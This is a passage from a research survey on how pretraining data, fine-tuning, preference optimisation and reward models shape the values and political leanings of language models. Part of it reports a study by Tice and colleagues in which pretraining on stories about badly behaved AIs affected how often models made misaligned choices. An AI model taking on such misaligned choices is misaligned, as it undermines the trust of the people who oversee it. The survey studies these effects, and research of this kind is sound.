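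The comparison across countries is again a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ in many other ways. Developers may also treat languages differently on purpose. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* stresses that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a Chinese model's cautious answer may result from legal compliance as well as from the corpus. Legal compliance is a weaker explanation for models from companies outside China. The case for training text rests on the combined findings that the text is in open corpora, that models can complete it, and that adding more of it moves the answers in the observed direction.

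On moral questions, models don't seem to adopt the values of whichever community's language they are using. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one set of dilemmas, speakers of each language had supplied reference judgements. The models' agreement with these judgements, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On a separate set of dilemmas of Chinese origin, the models agreed with the Chinese annotators slightly more in English than in Chinese, and most of all in Russian.

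The explanations varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues studied the explanations from one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, and found that utilitarian reasoning, which judges an action by its consequences, was the most common kind in five of the six languages. In Hindi, reasoning from duty was the most common. This fits some research on South Asian values, but it is unclear how much it shows. A score of 0.32 may mean that the models' Hindi answers express un-Indian values, or it may just mean that their Hindi is poor. The Hindi explanations were also shorter, which leaves less room for weighing consequences.

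The two sets of results are compatible if associations differ by subject. State-coordinated outlets write a large share of the Chinese text about China's leaders, which makes that text distinctive. Stories about broken promises and selfish relatives exist in every language, and a model that learned mostly from English may apply roughly the same ideas to all of them.

### Whether models mirror the internet

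Language models partly reflect the internet. The corpora in Ceron and colleagues' study came from different developers with different filters, yet they lean the same way on the same policies. Documents classed as slanted and coming from left-leaning news outlets make up 1.09% of OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus and only 0.10% of its last one, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents barely changes, from 1.77 to 1.66. Filtering for quality seems to preserve the overall direction of the lean, but it can change the strength. On free-market economic policy, the two least curated corpora had roughly twice as strong a stance as OLMo 3's.

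Tice and colleagues filtered text by subject with a blocklist, which cut misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other without anyone writing new documents. Developers who decide that a corpus should contain fewer gloomy stories about robots, or fewer forum threads, are making their own choices about its content rather than inheriting them from the web.

Some training text also influences a base model more than other text, because a page's effect can depend on when it appears. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them only in the final tenth of base-model training. Developers often save their most carefully selected text for this period, so a fairly small selection may have a disproportionate influence on the model.

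The choice of training languages may also affect a model's values. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* contrasts YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English, with Claude, which supports all the official languages of the United Nations. Russian text probably makes up a larger share of YandexGPT's corpus and may have more effect on its answers. But a developer's region also affects the choice of data within each language and the moderation rules for the output, and outsiders who see only the answers can't easily separate these influences.

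It is also unclear whose values a model would reflect if it mirrored its pretraining text. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* quotes the magazine's finding that models, answering in English, were often more extreme than the average respondent in every country surveyed. A model that accurately reflected the world's population would fall within the range of those national averages. The web over-represents people who write a lot, which could explain part of the gap. The way models choose answers may explain another part. If 60% of relevant passages support a view and a model always gives its most probable answer, it will express that view 100% of the time. *The Economist* also points to post-training as one way that subjective judgements enter.

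Most of this evidence doesn't show whether a model's leanings came from pretraining or from later training. The commercial models in *The Economist*'s test and in Waight and colleagues' audits were finished products, and outsiders had no base versions to compare them with. OLMo 3 allows that comparison, but its fine-tuning examples lean left even more heavily than its web text, so a left-leaning answer from the final model could come from either. A base model's leanings can also affect later training indirectly, for instance through a reward model built from it.

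Tice and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of pretraining, since they gave all four of their models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text. That difference came from pretraining and persisted through more than two million example conversations. The model pretrained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, even someone who knew exactly what was in a corpus could wrongly predict whether it would make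 the finished model behave better or worse.

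## Which stage of post-training changes values

Post-training can preserve, strengthen or replace the leanings a model has from pretraining, and the finished model's answers don't show which happened. To find out, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and ask each one the same questions. They consistently find that supervised fine-tuning can change values a lot, but their results for preference optimisation conflict.

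### Measuring value drift

Bhatia and colleagues define value drift as a shift in the values a model expresses over the course of training. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration, the death penalty and climate change. They took the questions from 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, after discarding those that only asked for facts. At each checkpoint, the model answers every question five times. GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer expresses support, neutrality or opposition, and the averages for each topic form its stance vector, such as (0.30, 0.60, 0.10). Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 25,000 of the answers and chose the same label as GPT-4o 93% of the time.

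They calculate two numbers from these vectors. Drift magnitude is the change in one stance between the start and the end of a training stage:

M = v_end − v_start

If the neutral share rises from 0.60 to 0.80, M is +0.20. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps before the stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest level. A drift time of 0.1 means the stance came within that margin in the first tenth of the stage's steps.

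Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), on two widely used datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. They used about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca has about 52,000 task-like examples that an earlier OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written ones.

Training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's share of neutral responses on immigration by 0.38, and the share peaked after about 9% of the training. That was roughly the first saved checkpoint, since checkpoints were 500 steps apart in a run of about 6,000, so the change may have come sooner. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its neutral share by only 0.01 and its supportive share by 0.15.

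The models seem to have copied these stances from the data. Bhatia and colleagues searched each dataset for examples related to their questions and classified them in the same way. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Much of the neutrality that Llama learned was therefore probably GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and the view on immigration that a model picks up is a side effect.

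This can be consistent with Ceron and colleagues' finding that OLMo 3's base model already had much the same pattern of political stances as its training text. Their correlation does not measure how strong the stances are, so it would not show whether fine-tuning had weakened all of them and made neutral answers more common.

### Preference optimisation and the value gap

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models further with three methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm used in classic RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on preference pairs and compares the model with a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model. SimPO also trains directly on preference pairs, but it has no reference model, and its training signal weakens once the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one by a set margin. The pairs came from UltraFeedback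 and HH-RLHF, two standard public datasets.

They conclude that preference optimisation causes "minimal to no value drift", but their UltraFeedback results only partly support this. Support for abortion rose by 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the method, but support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Those two increases are too large to call minimal, since both exceed the 0.15 that Alpaca added to support for immigration, which they count as evidence that fine-tuning shapes values. They also write that DPO caused slightly more change than the other methods. This is true for abortion, but SimPO moved the model most on immigration and climate change. The drifts were smaller than the one WildChat caused.

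Bhatia and colleagues attribute the limited drift to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair take nearly the same stance. They measure the gap as the Euclidean distance between the two responses' stance vectors. Responses at (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.7, 0.3, 0) are 0.14 apart, while a response that fully supports immigration and one that fully opposes it are 1.41 apart, the maximum. Most pairs in both datasets had a very small gap and differed mainly in features such as length, tone and style.

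The quantity that DPO minimises shows why the gap should matter. For each pair, it is

loss = −log σ(β × (g_chosen − g_rejected))

where g is how far the log-probability of a response has risen above its level in the reference model, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two gains counts. If both responses are equally cautious about immigration, a more cautious model would raise both gains by about the same amount, which hardly reduces the loss.

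To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting the value in question and one opposing it. They made two versions of this dataset, one in which the supporting response was always the chosen one and one in which the opposing response was. The table shows the results for Llama-3-3B fine-tuned on WildChat, next to the UltraFeedback results, which appear to come from the same starting model.

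| Topic | Method | UltraFeedback: change in support | Supporting response chosen: change in support | Opposing response chosen: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
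| Climate change | PPO | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Climate change | DPO | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Climate change | SimPO | +0.27 | +0.24 | +0.02 |

With DPO, widening the gap had a large effect, larger than Bhatia and colleagues' description suggests. They write that DPO moves a model only partway when the chosen stance conflicts with what fine-tuning taught. But on climate change, DPO lowered the model's average support by 0.40, so support must have been at least that high after fine-tuning. Opposition still rose by 0.57 and became the majority stance.

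The value gap explains the results for the other two methods, PPO and SimPO, less well. On immigration and climate change, both raised support more with UltraFeedback, whose pairs hardly differ in stance, than with the synthetic pairs. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so those runs were longer. Its preferred answers may also be more forthcoming in general. A model that had learned from WildChat to refuse would then refuse less, and some of its new answers would count as support even if no pair favoured a supportive answer.

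Bhatia and colleagues also used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO, following earlier work on each method. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, so part of DPO's larger drift may come from the higher rate rather than from the DPO loss.

PPO does not always preserve values either. When training started from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca and the preference data marked the opposing response as chosen, PPO raised opposition by 0.42 on climate change and 0.54 on progressive economic policy, more than DPO did. The paper gives identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B in this condition, apparently because of a copying error, so it is unclear which model the figures describe.

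### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Bhatia and colleagues ran their own training, while *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows a published model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through every stage of its training. The research institute Ai2 released the model with its data and a checkpoint for each stage. After pretraining, the model went through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples and then on ordinary instructions, followed by DPO and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked.

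Each of the test's 43,960 requests sets two values from a list of 265 against each other. A judging model rates each response from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured) on both values, and the value with the higher rating wins. Bradley-Terry scores calculated from these wins rank the values for each checkpoint.

The ranking changed most during instruction fine-tuning and DPO, less during fine-tuning on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness" rose during fine-tuning, when the data included examples meant to teach safe behaviour. They fell again during DPO and ranked low in the final model. Many of these values rise and fall together because they depend on whether the model refuses, so the result may reflect one large change in behaviour more than dozens of separate ones, but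 DPO still partly undid the effect of fine-tuning.

The preference data may explain why. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developer's technical report, describes pairs in which the chosen response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct version used about 260,000 pairs, some of which a GPT model had judged. The contrast is meant to improve the quality of responses, but models so different in size could also differ in which requests they help with, and DPO would reinforce that difference too.

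Reinforcement learning probably changed little because it rewarded the model for passing checks on mathematics, code and instruction-following, none of which favours a view on trauma or luxury. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can't be the reason, since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had none.

Tülu 3 shows a less regular pattern. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that this model had picked up from its fine-tuning data. Some grew stronger during DPO and reinforcement learning and others weakened, in a way the researchers could not predict, but the habits generally did not disappear.

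### Predicting the change from the data

If the data determine which values change, it should be possible to predict the change before any training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tries this with activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. For each preference pair, the method subtracts the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one. It also uses example responses to find a direction in the activations, u, that represents each value. The prediction for a value v is then

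score(v) = average over pairs of (a_chosen − a_rejected) · u_v

The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score means that the chosen responses tend to differ from the rejected ones in the direction of that value. The scores rank the values by how much each should rise, but they don't predict the size of any change.

This worked fairly well for Olmo's DPO stage. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect match. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* extends the test to more models and to supervised fine-tuning, where it compares each example response with the one the model would have written itself. It also tries two alternatives to activations. The correlations were mostly positive, and 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions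 as all of it, but the paper describes its overall results as "somewhat inconclusive". Some of the success may also come from just predicting whether the model will refuse more or less.

The method failed for both of Olmo's fine-tuning rounds and for DPO on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. In that data, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. Instead, the model became less safe, because even the chosen responses were much less safe than what it would have written without the training. The effect of a preference pair therefore depends on the model being trained as well as on the difference in values between the two responses.

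Tracing an existing habit to its source seems even harder. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an attempt to stop Olmo from telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% of documents that various tracing methods picked out did not make the phrase rarer. For most behaviours, filtering with these methods worked no better than removing documents at random.

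### Polite speech and the starting model

The starting model also matters for subtler trade-offs. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how models weigh honesty against kindness. In one scenario, a speaker privately rates a cake someone has baked from one to five stars. The model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind often choose an indirect remark, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing".

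Murthy and colleagues fitted a formula from research on human politeness to these choices. It gives each possible remark a utility:

U = w_inf × informativeness + w_soc × kindness + w_pre × presentation

Informativeness is how well the listener could infer the true rating from the remark, and kindness is how good the remark would make the cake seem. Presentation is how well the remark conveys the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be seen as having. Remarks with higher utility are more probable, so researchers can infer from a model's choices the weight it gives each of the three.

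Murthy and colleagues ran eight training set-ups, which combined two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two methods (DPO and PPO). The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on informativeness and HH-RLHF to more weight on kindness, as their designs would suggest. But Qwen put more weight on informativeness than Llama throughout, whatever the dataset or method, and the two models' profiles did not converge. They conclude that the base model and pretraining data may matter more than the feedback data.

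The results don't quite support the claim about pretraining, because the models that Murthy and colleagues call base models are instruct versions, which had already been through their developers' own post-training. Qwen's greater weight on informativeness could therefore come from its pretraining text, its fine-tuning examples or its earlier preference data. All eight set-ups also began with a round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which may have reduced the differences between the starting models. Preference training then made only one pass through the data, so it had limited opportunity to override the values the models already had.

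### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues recorded stances on public issues, while the Olmo test ranked 265 values, many of them about safety. A model could become more willing to help with a risky request without changing what it says about abortion. A ranking also shows only relative change, so nobody can say whether Olmo's shift during DPO was larger or smaller than a 0.27 rise in support. Murthy and colleagues' weights describe a third thing, how a model phrases an awkward truth.

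In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using the same measure at every stage. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers, and built training sets in which from 0% to 100% of the examples gave the first group's answer. In one experiment, they fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the different mixtures. The resulting models' answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and the researchers then tried to bring the models back to an even balance.

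A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture restored the balance in all eleven models. Balanced DPO changed them little, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing examples. Some training paths that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, could not restore the balance in certain models with any mixture. GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of several answers the model generates, so if the model gives the same answer every time, the rewards don't differ and there is little to learn from.

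These results suggest a reason why the stages behave differently. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model writes what the examples contain, so a balanced set of examples pulls a one-sided model towards the middle. In a balanced set of preference pairs, half push the model one way and half the other, so their effects largely cancel out and the model stays where it was.

Liu and colleagues also found that every sequence of training methods could exaggerate the imbalance in its data. For example, if more than half of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model tended to give it even more often. The size of this effect depended more on the sequence of methods than on the choice of model. Murthy and colleagues found that the starting model mattered most, an apparent contradiction that may come from differences in the experiments. Liu and colleagues trained true base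 models directly on the opinions they measured, while Murthy and colleagues used models with a long training history and feedback data that was mostly about other topics.

The claim that fine-tuning sets a model's values and later stages do not change them is therefore too broad. It holds roughly for stances on public issues when the preference pairs have a small value gap, though even there support for climate action rose noticeably. All the evidence fits a more limited claim, that supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards whatever values its examples express, whether or not anyone intended to teach them. Preference optimisation moves it towards whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, so its effect can range from almost nothing to a reversed stance. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks barely changed Olmo 3's values, but this result comes from a single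 model.

### From small open models to commercial systems

These models all have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and leading commercial systems are almost certainly much larger. Commercial developers also repeat and combine stages in ways the experiments don't reproduce. The closest evidence from a commercial system is Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*. An interpretability team applied Gemini's fine-tuning data to a version of the model that had only been pretrained. Most of the safety-relevant properties the team studied seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the team, which warns that it may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

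Reinforcement learning may still influence Gemini's values. Fine-tuning examples often come from earlier models, so a trait could arise during one model's reinforcement learning and reach the next model through its fine-tuning data. Knowing which stage introduced a trait also doesn't make it easy to remove. The same Google DeepMind team reports in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* that filtering out fine-tuning examples with undesirable properties often works surprisingly poorly.

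Ai2 describes how the research company Goodfire could change one part of Olmo's training and compare the result with the official checkpoints, because every stage was open. Only the developer can make that comparison for a closed model, and would have to repeat it whenever the preference data changed.

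## What reward models favour

In classic RLHF, a model trained on a reward model's scores keeps some of its earlier habits. Two models trained with the same reward can therefore end up favouring different values if they started with different probabilities for the same responses.

### How the reward and the starting point combine

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, training looks for the model π that maximises

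average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero if nothing has changed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible response and r(x, y) is its reward. π_base(y | x) is the probability of that response before this stage of training, and π_r(y | x) is its probability afterwards. The base model is whatever model enters this stage, and it has normally had some fine-tuning already. β sets how much the reward counts relative to staying close to the base model, and is the reciprocal of the β in the DPO loss. Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

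Suppose a prompt allows only two answers, "Love" and "Freedom". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward for "Freedom" is one unit higher, and β is 1. The numerators are 0.6 for "Love" and 0.4 × 2.72, or about 1.09, for "Freedom". Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.36 and 0.64, so "Freedom" is now more likely. If the base model had given them 0.8 and 0.2, the same difference in reward would have left "Love" more likely, at about 0.60.

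In both cases, the reward multiplies the odds of "Freedom" against "Love" by 2.72. With β = 3, it multiplies them by about 20, and "Freedom" reaches 93% in the first model and 83% in the second. A strong enough reward can therefore outweigh the base model's preference, although promoting an answer that the base model almost never gives takes a stronger reward. Real training only approximates this solution, and the formula doesn't apply where developers leave out the penalty, as with Olmo 3.

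### Reward models built on different language models

The formula takes the reward as given, but a reward model could keep some leanings of the language model it started from. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "love" highest, while the Llama-based model favoured versions of "freedom".

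Across all ten models, the evidence for an effect of the base model was weaker. On its own, the choice of base model explained about a quarter of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were. Leaderboard position explained far more, and the base model added little once the analysis included both. The two effects were hard to separate because three of the four Gemma-based models were near the top of the leaderboard.

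In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues expanded the test to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. As answers, they scored words from a list that psychologists had validated, covering agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("friends", "love"). For the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing, so the models weren't just giving certain words high scores regardless of the question.

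The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the rankings followed a bell curve, a random ranking from the group with the higher average would be higher than a random ranking from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The contrast is also only relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, where a reward has most influence on training. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

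A second word list, covering five moral foundations, gave less clear results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. A model that ranks "loyalty" higher as an answer to both questions may just score the word highly whatever the question.

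### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues next compared the probabilities that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to 82 nouns from the agency and communion list. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so it existed before any training on preference data.

They also used the formula in reverse. Any two language models define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first into the second:

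r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(π_2(y | x) / π_1(y | x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. In the example above, "Freedom" rose from 0.40 to 0.64, a log ratio of 0.48, and "Love" fell from 0.60 to 0.36, a log ratio of −0.52. The two log ratios differ by 1, the reward the example started with.

On a full vocabulary, the raw log ratio gives extreme scores to tokens that neither model would ever write. If one model gives a fragment of code a chance of one in a billion and the other one in a trillion, the ratio is enormous but has no practical effect. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

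score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

To check this score, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words, including "duty" and "obedience", and those ten words received the highest scores. They then scored the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B for the "greatest thing ever" question. Out of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

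The gap between the two words generally widened with model size. This could be because larger models have stronger leanings, or because they put more of their probability on a single answer, which would also raise the weighted score. These comparisons used only one question.

### How much preference data reduces the difference

To see whether preference data removes these leanings, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through the run and never closed.

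They then trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, and they estimate that offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and a gap remained between it and the other two after training on about 100,000 pairs.

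Other researchers had trained Gemma- and Llama-based reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, and these still showed a large gap. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings, so these models don't show the effect of ordinary training on that many pairs.

The controlled runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing power, and full training might change the models more. They also started from instruction-tuned versions, so only the separate comparison of pretrained models links the difference to pretraining. If two reward models do converge, that shows the preference data had more influence than the starting model, not that their shared ranking matches what people value.

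### From single words to whole responses

People rarely ask a chatbot for a one-word answer, but researchers use single words because they can score every possible one, which is impossible for long replies. Christian and colleagues extended the 2025 study with a search algorithm that builds high-scoring answers of several tokens, and they found similar patterns. Because the algorithm optimised these answers for their scores, they may not resemble anything a model would normally write.

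When a reward model scores a full reply about a care home, a slight preference for words about independence may matter much less than accuracy, length and tone. It could still decide between two replies that are otherwise alike, as replies often are when one model writes both. The one-word results therefore show that reward models can inherit a preference, but not how much it affects ordinary replies.

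In at least one case, bias does affect the scores a reward model gives to whole responses. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which a reward model from the Skywork series scored the same response under two prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The response scored systematically higher when the prompt indicated a white or male person. For example, responses written for the white version of a prompt scored 0.331 points higher with that version than with the Black version. However, this bias relates to whom the response concerns rather than the values it expresses.

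What reward models appear to favour also depends on how researchers pose the task. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested whether reward models score the more pleasant of two situations higher, using a dataset based on utilitarian ethics. When the prompt was a general question, five leading models did little better than chance, or worse. When the prompt explicitly asked for a pleasant situation, they chose correctly 69% to 79% of the time on the standard test set. The first result alone could have suggested that the models had no preference for wellbeing.

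Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that leading reward models favoured continuations that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured ones that matched stereotypes about gender and profession. An average over all four could be close to zero and look neutral. Across 24 models, scores on a standard benchmark correlated positively with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). A developer who chooses a reward model by its benchmark score therefore can't assume it is free of such leanings.

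### The raters and their instructions

Preference data can also add leanings that the language model didn't have. Christian and colleagues compared reward models' rankings of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts with those of 12,515 users of a website. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. A likely reason is that names of minority groups appear mostly in hateful examples, which raters rejected because of the insults. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to give the names themselves a low score as a side effect.

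Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce much of the preference data for the most popular models. A developer typically signs a contract with a data company, and the two agree on detailed instructions that include priorities and unusual cases. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks. The developer often discards much of the early data while the two sides work out what they want. The raters therefore work to a client's standard, but Lambert treats it as an open question whether they follow the instructions or their own values.

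The instructions usually ask for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and raters must decide what these mean in each case. For the care-home question, one rater might think it more helpful to recommend a home and another to suggest asking the mother, and both would be following the instructions. Raters often record how strongly they prefer a response, for instance on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for recording a tie. Lambert notes that developers usually reduce these ratings to a binary choice before training, so a barely preferred response counts as much as a strongly preferred one.

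### The values in three datasets

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find out which values such data contain. Five researchers from India, the United States, Nigeria and Pakistan sorted 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF into seven categories. Information seeking accounted for 37% of the examples and wisdom and knowledge for 31%, but justice and human or animal rights for only 3%. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4. In a check of 500 results, the classifier chose the right category 84% of the time.

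| Dataset | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, chosen responses | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected responses | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will handle justice and wellbeing poorly. But many of their categories describe the user's request more than a value in the response. Their wisdom and knowledge category, for example, includes a question about which branch of the US military has the most personnel. In HH-RLHF, the categories also have almost the same shares in the chosen and rejected responses. The raters may have had a clear preference about how to answer questions on rights, but these totals wouldn't show it.

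The small shares still matter because a reward model trained on few comparisons about rights has to extrapolate from other topics. The leanings of the language model it was built from probably have more influence in those cases.

### What averaging does to disagreement

A standard reward model gives a response one score, regardless of who is asking or who did the rating. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters prefer a care-home reply that puts the mother's independence first, and 30 prefer one that puts her safety first. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to responses instead of values, gives a best-fitting difference in reward of log(70/30), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if all 100 raters were torn and each chose independence 70% of the time, so the scores don't show whether the raters disagree with each other or are individually undecided.

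Training can then turn a majority preference into a nearly unanimous one. Suppose the main model starts out equally likely to give either reply. With β = 1, the formula gives the independence reply a probability of 70%, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 5, the probability is about 99%, so the model almost never gives the reply that nearly a third of raters preferred. Majority voting has a similar effect before training begins. If three raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority label, 78% of the labels will favour independence on average.

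If the minority view is more common in some groups than in others, those groups lose more. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, converted seven reward models' scores for survey answers into probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 groups in the United States. The models varied a lot in how well they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were mostly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were people from the American South with less formal education.

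That result could partly be an artefact of the method. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the options produces nearly equal probabilities, which would best match whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. Elle also found no evidence that changing the prompt steered the rewards towards particular groups. A developer may therefore be unable to recover a minority's preferences just by specifying in the prompt whose views to reflect.

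### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are much cheaper than people. Lambert dates the change to models about as capable as GPT-4, the first to give reliable feedback. In UltraFeedback, the first prominent dataset of this kind, models rated several responses to each prompt. Derived datasets pair the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Using models as judges avoids some of the problems of paid rating work, but the judge's leanings affect which response counts as better.

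*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) goes further by taking the preferences from the model being trained. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B rank responses, then fitted a separate reward model to each one's rankings. Each reward model scores responses on a written rubric with a weight for each criterion, so the researchers could change a weight and fine-tune the model on responses selected by the new scores. Their tests included 2,000 political questions.

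What a reward favours is easier to see when its weights are visible than when it gives a single unexplained score. But when a model judges its own replies, its leanings can enter both as the starting point in the formula and through the reward. If it already favours independence for elderly parents, it may also rank replies that support it higher, and training could then strengthen this preference even though no person expressed it.

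### Political lean in models trained for truth

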